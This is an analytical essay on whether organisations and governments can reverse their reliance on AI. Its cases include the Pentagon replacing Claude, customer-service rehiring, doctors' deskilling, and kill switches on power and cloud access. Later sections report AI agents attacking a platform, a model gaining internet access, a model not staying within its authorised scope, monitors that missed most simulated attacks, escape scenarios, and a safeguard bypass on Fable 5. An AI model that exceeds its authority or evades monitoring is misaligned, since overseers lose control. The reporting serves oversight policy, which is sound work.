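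On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the other designation was unlawful retaliation for what Anthropic had said, according to news stories quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Her decision did not end the removal, because on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models still risk breaching their government contracts.

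The majority's reasons concern reliance on a supplier. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that prevented it from doing some tasks officials requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

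The department has only partly escaped the danger the majority described. OpenAI and xAI accepted its contract terms, but they also train their own models and could change how those models behave. If the military cannot do the work without AI, it will remain vulnerable to the companies that supply its models.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is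 Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to use Claude again. Lin herself wrote that the military should have wide latitude to choose the companies it works with. The litigation is about the label and its effect on Anthropic's other business, and neither court questioned a customer's right to stop using a product. Davidmanheim's objection, that the law makes it hard for citizens to have an AI model switched off, applies to people who want to stop someone else from using one.

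### A removal that left AI in place

The case suggests that an organisation can remove an AI system even after building its work around it. The department moved most of the work off Claude in about six months, even though Claude was the only model on the classified networks, many of its users thought it better than the alternatives, and the country was at war. Hegseth could do this because he had authority over almost everyone involved and could punish those who refused. The chief executive of an insurance company has similar authority over a claims department, so a determined employer could probably do the same.

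The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the department did not have to fight the war without Claude while it looked for a replacement. It kept Claude running, by the BBC's account almost to the end, and moved work to other models as they became available. If Anthropic had cut off the service on 27 February, or if Claude had been found to be dangerous that day, the department would have had no other company's model on its classified networks, and nobody knows how it would have managed.

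Of the four levels of reversal, this was a change of supplier. Hegseth asked for another provider from the start, and Davies's test for an exemption was whether a viable alternative existed, which could include another company's AI. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. That conflicts with the complaints Reuters had heard from staff and contractors, one of whom said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his own policy, but the newer models may also have been better than the ones the staff and contractors had tried.

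Reuters found one clear exception. An official said staff were sometimes using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had done before. So staff could still do at least some of the work without AI. But the official did not say how much slower this was, or whether staff kept working this way after the new models arrived.

The department was encouraging its staff to use AI more while it was removing Claude. In July it was training sailors to build AI agents. One official told Vincent in September that subordinates had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the office. Another, who paid for Claude at home, estimated that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude. This official blamed the government's unclassified AI platform, which could not build agents or connect to email, rather than the replacement models.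 If the estimate is right for even a few kinds of work, staff with better access would lose much more by having to give up AI altogether.

An order to run Maven without any language model would be a harder test. Suppose that a thousand potential targets arrive each day, as Montgomery said, and that one analyst would need two days (an invented figure) to assess each without AI. The department would then need 2,000 analysts working every day to keep up. With 200, it could assess 100 targets a day. It could accept the slower pace, and some people would welcome fewer strikes, but a commander whose enemy kept using AI would have a strong argument against slowing down.

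Hegseth removed Claude because its supplier limited what the military could do with AI, and the replacements came with fewer limits. An official who wanted to withdraw AI because it was unsafe would instead be asking the department to accept less capability, and could not offer another company's model as a substitute if every model had the same fault.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and should use several. With several in service, it could probably replace the next supplier in much less than seven months. It would also have less reason to pay for analysts who can do the work without AI, since it would need them only if all the models failed at once.

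## Employers and workers who had to do without AI again

The Pentagon moved most of Claude's work to other AI models, so its staff rarely had to take it back. An employer that does return work to people needs enough of them who have the skill to do it and are willing to do it without AI. Two companies that changed their minds in 2025 provide evidence about the supply of people, and studies of doctors and programmers provide evidence about skill and willingness.

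### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. In its first month the chatbot handled two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the chatbot's success. Customers were reportedly as satisfied as they were with human agents, and they finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

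In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again because it had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, presented this as a reversal by a company that had called itself AI-first for years.

Klarna reversed less than that headline suggests. It laid off 700 people in 2022, but a spokesperson told Entrepreneur that those layoffs were unrelated to the chatbot. In 2025 Klarna ended a hiring freeze that Siemiatkowski had announced about 17 months earlier and that exempted only engineers. It was also still using "a few thousand" outsourced human agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Siemiatkowski was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which people log in and work remotely, and he hoped that they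 would eventually replace the outsourced agents. The new recruits would therefore take work from other people rather than from the chatbot. The chatbot's share of the work has apparently grown. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, it was doing the work of more than 850 agents by early 2026.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to replacing people with AI. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Calls went up instead, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). Managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the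 phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

The forecast looks odd because 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 people is about nine per person per working day. Unless the calls were very long, the bot could have done everything the bank expected without replacing all 45.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August the bank had admitted that it was wrong to declare the jobs redundant, which it confirmed to Information Age. It offered the 45 workers a choice between staying and leaving with a payout. All this took less than eight weeks, and the bank could keep people who already knew the job, so it avoided the slow rehiring and backlog of the claims-office example. The bank did not have to give up its bot to settle the dispute.

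Both companies kept using AI but found that they needed more people alongside it than they had expected, and both still had experienced people to call on. Both were also disappointed with their AI systems, whereas the forecasts of lock-in concern systems that work well.

### How often employers rehire

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks US layoffs, counted 87,714 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026, according to Forkast. It counted 54,836 in all of 2025, so the average monthly rate nearly quadrupled. If even a modest share of these employers reversed their cuts, far more people would be affected than at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank.

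Surveys suggest that many employers have refilled jobs they cut because of AI. In February 2026 Careerminds, a company that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs, polled 600 human-resources leaders who had made layoffs in the previous year. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that 32.7% of the organisations that had made AI-led layoffs had already refilled between a quarter and half of the jobs, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. On average, these organisations had therefore refilled somewhere between 26% and 60% of the jobs they cut. Careerminds has a commercial interest in layoffs looking hasty. The write-up of the survey by Innovative Human Capital recommends Careerminds' software for mapping employees' skills before a layoff.

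Other surveys had different results. According to Forkast, the recruitment company Robert Half found that only 29% to 32% of companies that had cut jobs because of AI had reopened them and rehired. The research company Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret their AI layoffs, and it expects employers to quietly reverse half of those layoffs. The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* adds that Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at significantly lower pay.

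Staff records are better evidence than what managers remember or regret. Visier, which sells software for analysing such records, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies around the world. Employers later rehired about 5.3% of the employees they had laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, and Visier could not explain why.

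The figures from Visier and Careerminds can both be right, because they measure different things. Visier counted people who came back after any kind of layoff, while Careerminds asked about jobs refilled after layoffs involving AI. A company that dismisses 100 clerks and then hires 50 cheaper ones abroad has refilled half the jobs without rehiring anyone. That may be good enough for a call centre, where new staff can learn quickly, but in work that takes years to learn, the company would have replaced the staff without recovering their skill. Some of these layoffs may also have had little to do with AI, which gives employers a convenient explanation for cuts they wanted anyway. Refilling those jobs would not be evidence about reliance on AI.

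A survey by the research company Gartner suggests that fallback capacity may cost less than it seems to. Gartner questioned 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. It found that 80% of the companies had cut their workforce, but that the cuts did not correlate with higher returns (Angelo 2026). For the insurer in the claims example, keeping 90 clerks meant paying 60 extra salaries. If companies that keep their staff do as well as companies that cut them, the extra clerks must be doing something useful, perhaps the checking and correcting that AI still needs. The saving from cutting staff could still appear later, as AI improves.

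Many AI projects never replace anyone. Ivanova cites an IBM survey in which only one project in four delivered its promised return, and even fewer were extended across the company. Abandoned trials are therefore common, but they are poor evidence that reliance can be reversed, because most probably end before anyone relies on the system.

### Doctors who examined patients without AI

Keeping experienced staff helps little if they lose the ability to work without AI. The best-known evidence that they might comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

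Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. They compared 648 unaided examinations from the following three months with 795 from the three months before the system arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

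The share of patients in whom they found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the margin of error, the drop could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. Doctors may mostly have missed growths that mattered less, though advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to be sure.

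AI may not have caused the fall. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, but the researchers could adjust for that. A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The falls were also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues accept that part of this could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

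Zhou (2025) added in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned every patient in the second unaided group. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also described a small withdrawal at her own hospital. Its doctors tried an AI system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The unit stopped using the system, which was easy because it had made no measurable difference. The unit is still discussing whether to bring one back.

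A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens after a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is quicker to establish than whether a growth is an adenoma, but it is a less well-tested measure. The two studies' detection rates therefore can't be compared directly, but the changes within each row of this table are informative.

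| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of what they gained from AI, but three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and those three had low detection rates. Among the other four, the detection rate barely changed, from 37.5% before AI to 38.8% after it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that doctors at this stage improve with practice, and an average of 17 months separated the first phase from the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

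Even so, the results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier value. In Norway, after AI was removed, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times their earlier value for the less experienced doctors (lower end of the margin of error, 0.79) and 0.93 times for the experienced ones (lower end, 0.76). The experienced group is the weaker test because AI had not helped those doctors. Some may have ignored it, and so had no reason to become dependent on it.

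Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If working with AI makes doctors less attentive on the days without it, the effect could fade once they stop using it altogether. Budzyń and colleagues also suspected a loss of motivation and focus, which is easier to believe than doctors forgetting within three months what they had practised for decades. The quality of examinations at a hospital that gave up AI might then dip temporarily, which the hospital could manage by allowing more time for each one.

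A third study found no decline even while AI stayed in use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023. According to an author commentary on the study, doctors with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change. However, ordinary improvement over the three years could again have masked some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

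If the Polish result is real, AI could look more useful than it is because it makes doctors' unaided work worse. Before they ever used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the months after it arrived, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. A manager with no records from earlier years could compare only the last two figures, and would conclude that AI was helping and should stay.

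### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

Experiments on programmers have had the opposite problem, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out. In August 2025 METR began a study of 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier study. Each developer listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared how long they took. METR (2026) reported that recruitment had become harder because more developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves.

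Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

Withholding tasks from an experiment can distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Together they take 110 hours by hand and 92 with AI, a saving of 16%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment finds no saving.

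METR's earlier study, from the first half of 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new study, AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones, but the margin of error for each group includes no effect. METR cannot rely on developers' own estimates of the time saved, because its earlier study found that these can be quite unreliable. A reanalysis posted on a forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speedup in METR's data at about 6%. When it allowed for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured a high figure, it estimated a speedup of about 20%.

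Lower pay explains some of the reluctance. METR paid $150 an hour in the earlier study and $50 in the later one, and a developer who turned down $50 might have accepted the old rate. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes the main reason was that developers had higher expectations of AI. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks so that developers can't choose the ones that suit them.

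These developers had a median of ten years' experience and could program without AI. One of them compared doing too much of it "the old fashioned way" to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Turning down a research project is much easier than defying an employer. But an employer that withdrew AI while its competitors still offered it might need to pay such people more or accept that some would leave. The Pentagon's staff complained about having to learn different AI tools. A company going back to unaided work would be asking for a bigger sacrifice, even though its older staff would need no training.

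The productivity studies of software companies cannot show how many people would stay if AI were withdrawn, so they give an incomplete estimate of the resulting losses. METR's difficulties suggest that this question will become harder to study as reliance grows, because a proper comparison needs volunteers willing to give up AI.

### People who never learned to work unaided

The bank's staff, the doctors and the programmers could all fall back on skills they had learned without AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The medical evidence gives some reason to think such skills survive a few months or years of using AI.

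That reassurance weakens as these people retire or move to other work, at a rate that depends on how long their replacements take to train. Klarna is recruiting agents from among its own customers, who already know the product, so it could presumably rebuild a customer-service team quickly. A hospital could not replace its colonoscopy specialists as quickly. Research cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees needed about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach an adequate detection rate. At ten examinations a week, that is more than a year and a half of practice, on top of medical school.

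The most important missing evidence concerns people who have worked with AI since their first day. To find out how they would cope without it, hospitals could train some beginners with AI and others without, then have both groups work unaided long enough to see whether the first group catches up. Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with AI and then without it, or the other way round, but these would not settle the question if the doctors had already learned the job.

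Records of what organisations do when an AI service fails would also help, because an outage removes AI from many users at once, including those who would not have volunteered to work without it. But most people can postpone a morning's work until the service returns, so an outage would have to last weeks to show whether they could do the work themselves. Even then, a trainee who had only ever worked with AI might need hundreds more examinations to do it well.

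## Human control over power, chips and data centres

People could shut down an AI system on purpose, as well as lose it to an outage, because every AI system runs on machines that people build, power, cool and repair. If being able to shut these systems down is enough, reliance on AI will stay reversible however fast it grows. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Donald Trump giving a short version of this argument: people will "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

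A stronger version of the argument does not depend on a special device. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until chips process it. Serving a leading model to millions of people takes many thousands of specialised chips, which companies put in data centres too large to hide or move. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is about 1% of Texas's record electricity demand. Nearly all the power the data centre uses turns into heat, so the chips would soon have to stop if the cooling failed.

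Accidents confirm that these sites are fragile. A data centre in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate project, went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

The argument also applies to an AI system that behaves badly. Developers might fail to train a model to accept shutdown, or might misunderstand what it is doing, but even a system that follows no commands stops when its chips lose power. But someone with the authority and means to cut that power has to learn of the danger in time.

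### Who can cut each link

An AI service depends on a chain of suppliers, and different people can stop the supply at different points. The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the hours in the last row, which come from the suspension of an Anthropic model in June 2026.

| Link | Who can cut it | By what authority | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Governments of the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Export controls | Over years, because installed chips keep working |
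| Data centre | The company that runs it | Ownership | Minutes to hours |
| Grid connection | The grid operator or local utility | Electricity law, mainly for emergencies | Minutes, if there is a remote switch |
| On-site generation | The owner, the fuel supplier or a court | Ownership, contract or environmental law | Minutes for the owner, months or longer for a court |
| Network | Telecommunications companies | Contract or government order | Hours or days, since large sites have several connections |
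| Cloud account | The AI supplier or cloud company | Contract or government order | Seconds for one customer, hours for everyone |

An embargo on chips would limit how many new data centres companies could build, but existing ones would keep running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license". Whoever issued the licences could stop chips already in use. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that engineers would have to harden them against tampering and countries would have to agree to build them into every advanced chip. Agreement looks difficult, because a government that issued the licences could also switch off other countries' AI.

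Operators can stop an AI system most precisely through its cloud account. The software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. The insurer in the earlier example could use such a product to stop its claims system while keeping its other software running. Unlike cutting the power, though, this method depends on the software that enforces it still working.

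Cutting networks is much less precise. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation analysis of how people could respond to an AI system that had escaped control and copied itself widely. The options were to shut down parts of the internet, release another AI system to hunt the first, or destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Each had an uncertain chance of success and risked great damage to everyone else. An ordinary service whose supplier obeys the law would not require such measures, which are relevant only if people no longer know which machines to switch off.

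People also have to notice that something is wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to trace an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to its own agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In its new procedure, an AI monitor reads other AI systems' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

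A test at Anthropic suggests that such monitors can miss a lot. According to Axios, the company's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. It never caught 20 of them, and it caught only eight every time. If each attack ran once in every trial, the monitoring caught between 23% and 47% of attempts. The test attacks were specially designed, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot. Still, being able to shut a system down quickly is of limited use if nobody realises for a week that they should.

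### The emergency switch in Texas

In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which allows the grid operator to disconnect data centres and other large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls this the "so-called 'kill switch'".

The switch is for a "firm load shed", in which a grid operator cuts off customers who pay for uninterrupted power when the whole grid might otherwise collapse. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* section requires utilities to have a protocol for cutting off these customers and to install any necessary equipment before connecting them. According to Utility Dive, the rule covers users of 75 megawatts or more that connect from January 2026, so it does not require the equipment at Texas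 data centres that were already running. A separate, voluntary scheme buys reductions in demand from large users and gives them at least 24 hours' notice.

A data centre with enough backup generators can keep running without the grid. Under another part of the Act, the authorities can tell a large customer either to start its backup generators or to reduce its use, so such a data centre could comply without switching off any chips. The legislature wanted to protect the grid from data centres, and an official who considered an AI model dangerous could use this law against it only if the state were short of electricity. Texas has at least shown that a government can require a remote switch as a condition of connection, and a legislature could use the same method to require one for other emergencies.

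Abbott intervened again on 3 August 2026. He told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, to audit all new data centres and connect none until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers must disclose, including their owners, finances and use of power and water. The list does not include what the computers will do, so the state would not learn from the audit which sites will run AI that a hospital or a bank depends on.

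The pause affected a queue of more than 1,800 projects, which had requested a total of 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The state's record demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts. Many of the projects will probably never be built, because developers sometimes apply for several similar sites when they intend to build only one. The 2025 Act makes them disclose this, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.

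ERCOT responded at once by postponing the study that would have decided how much power the first group of projects could have. In late August it was aiming to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Developers had reason to complain about the delay, because most had just had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to be included in the study, or $3.75 million for a 75-megawatt site.

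The directive applied only to projects waiting to connect, and data centres already running kept their power. Governor Abbott could halt so many projects with a letter partly because no customers were using them yet. He acted at the stage when, by Collingridge's account, control is still easy. The pause may slow the growth of reliance on AI, but it does not require anyone to give up a service. If he had ordered running data centres to close, the businesses that used them would have objected.

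### Shared buildings and private turbines

Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything in it, but people will usually want to stop only one model or one use of it. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT run in several data centres at once, and one data centre may serve several companies. According to Axios, xAI sells computing capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic and at Colossus 2 to Google. Cutting the power to Colossus 2 to stop xAI's models might therefore interrupt Google's work too.

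Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model runs in four equally large data centres and fills a quarter of each. If a regulator closes one, the supplier can keep the service going by using a third of each of the other three. If the regulator closes all four, the model stops, but so does three times as much other computing, some of which might handle hospital records or payments unrelated to AI. The regulator would do better to order the supplier to stop the model, and would need to cut the power only if the supplier refused or had lost control.

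Private power stations put some sites outside the grid operator's control. Musk built Colossus 1 in a few months with mobile gas turbines and connected it to the grid later. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued over Colossus 1, but this has not deterred him from using turbines at Colossus 2. In July 2026 he bought a company that makes mobile turbines.

Restrictions on grid connections give developers a reason to build data centres that don't rely on the grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the Texas directive may not cover sites that generate all their own power, or those in the roughly 50 counties outside the region served by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers who need power quickly to consider ways to start work without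 ERCOT. If many take this advice, the state will be able to disconnect fewer data centres.

A data centre that generates its own power still depends on other people. Its turbines need gas and mechanics, and its owner has to answer to courts and environmental regulators. Critics quoted by Axios also argue that off-grid sites could be slower and more expensive to build. For now, private generation makes a large data centre harder, but far from impossible, to stop without its owner's consent.

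### What developers stopped in 2026

AI companies halted parts of their own work several times in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background the July attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. The company also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

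In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered "internal inference", the company's own use of these models.

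For those 11 days OpenAI stopped using AI for some of its own work, which is more relevant to whether reliance on AI can be reversed than a halt in training is. But the restriction applied to its most advanced models, so staff could presumably still use older ones. Before it resumed using the restricted models, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents test its defences, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It therefore relied on AI to make its models safe enough to use again, and it might have needed a longer pause if people had done the testing alone.

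Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the repairs were sufficient. METR and another evaluation organisation, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

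Anthropic also announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All these decisions delayed or restricted work inside the companies. Customers kept the models they already had, and nobody could have come to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had never been on sale. The pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of the two insurers' dilemma, since OpenAI stopped for a while without waiting for its rivals. But an 11-day interruption is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a product that earns money. After a public failure, OpenAI also had a strong interest in showing that it could control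 its systems.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models, and customers lost access to them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations.

On Friday 12 June, at 1 p.m. in Washington, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models because of a national security threat. They gave it 90 minutes, according to a single unnamed source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that forbade it to give any foreign national access without a licence and threatened "criminal and civil penalties". By 9:59 p.m., according to aicentral's *Grounded*, requests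 to either model returned an error message that directed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The letter applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a minor flaw should not be cause for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

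Researchers at Amazon had discovered the flaw when they found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards so that it identified weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Lutnick's letter raised the broader concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

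The government's legal authority was uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert said that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that export rules covered a model that customers use remotely, since the company does not send it abroad. Anthropic still complied that evening. It was preparing a stock market listing, so it had good reason not to test the law by defying the order. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* calls the order the US government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

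The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, between 18 and 19 days after the suspension. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, complained that the government had revoked the technology "inside ninety minutes". Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes him as saying that teams lost access overnight, without warning or recourse. He seems to have mistaken the officials' deadline for the time the withdrawal took. On the accounts above, it took up to nine hours from the first call and under five from the letter, which is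 still very fast for a product with customers worldwide.

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude. The main reason for the difference is probably that the military had been building its work around Claude for up to two years, while Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic also controlled its own servers, whereas the Pentagon had to find and rebuild systems in many offices. Hardly any customer could have dismissed staff or redesigned a department because of Fable 5 by 12 June, and those who had moved their work to it could go back to Opus 4.8. On the four levels of reversal, these customers gave up one model but kept their supplier and their reliance on AI.

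The suspension is therefore good evidence that a government can have a commercial AI model withdrawn within hours, but poor evidence of how much harm a withdrawal can cause. The harm would have been much greater if the order had covered every Claude model, or if it had come after two years instead of three days.

### Copies that no one can recall

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because every copy ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or by companies it had arrangements with. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but it cannot stop a firm that has already downloaded the parameters from using them. Tandon told Business Standard that such models "cannot be revoked by anyone's directive", which he regarded as an advantage for customers.

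Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, drew a similar lesson from the suspension and urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open-source models, even if these take more effort to run. If many customers did so, the government would have made other models harder to withdraw by withdrawing this one. It is too early to know whether they will, and Tandon conceded that the best closed models were still more capable.

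In Anthropic's tests, the models that could find the same software weaknesses included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. An American government order could remove Fable 5 from the market, but the ability to find these weaknesses would still be available in other models.

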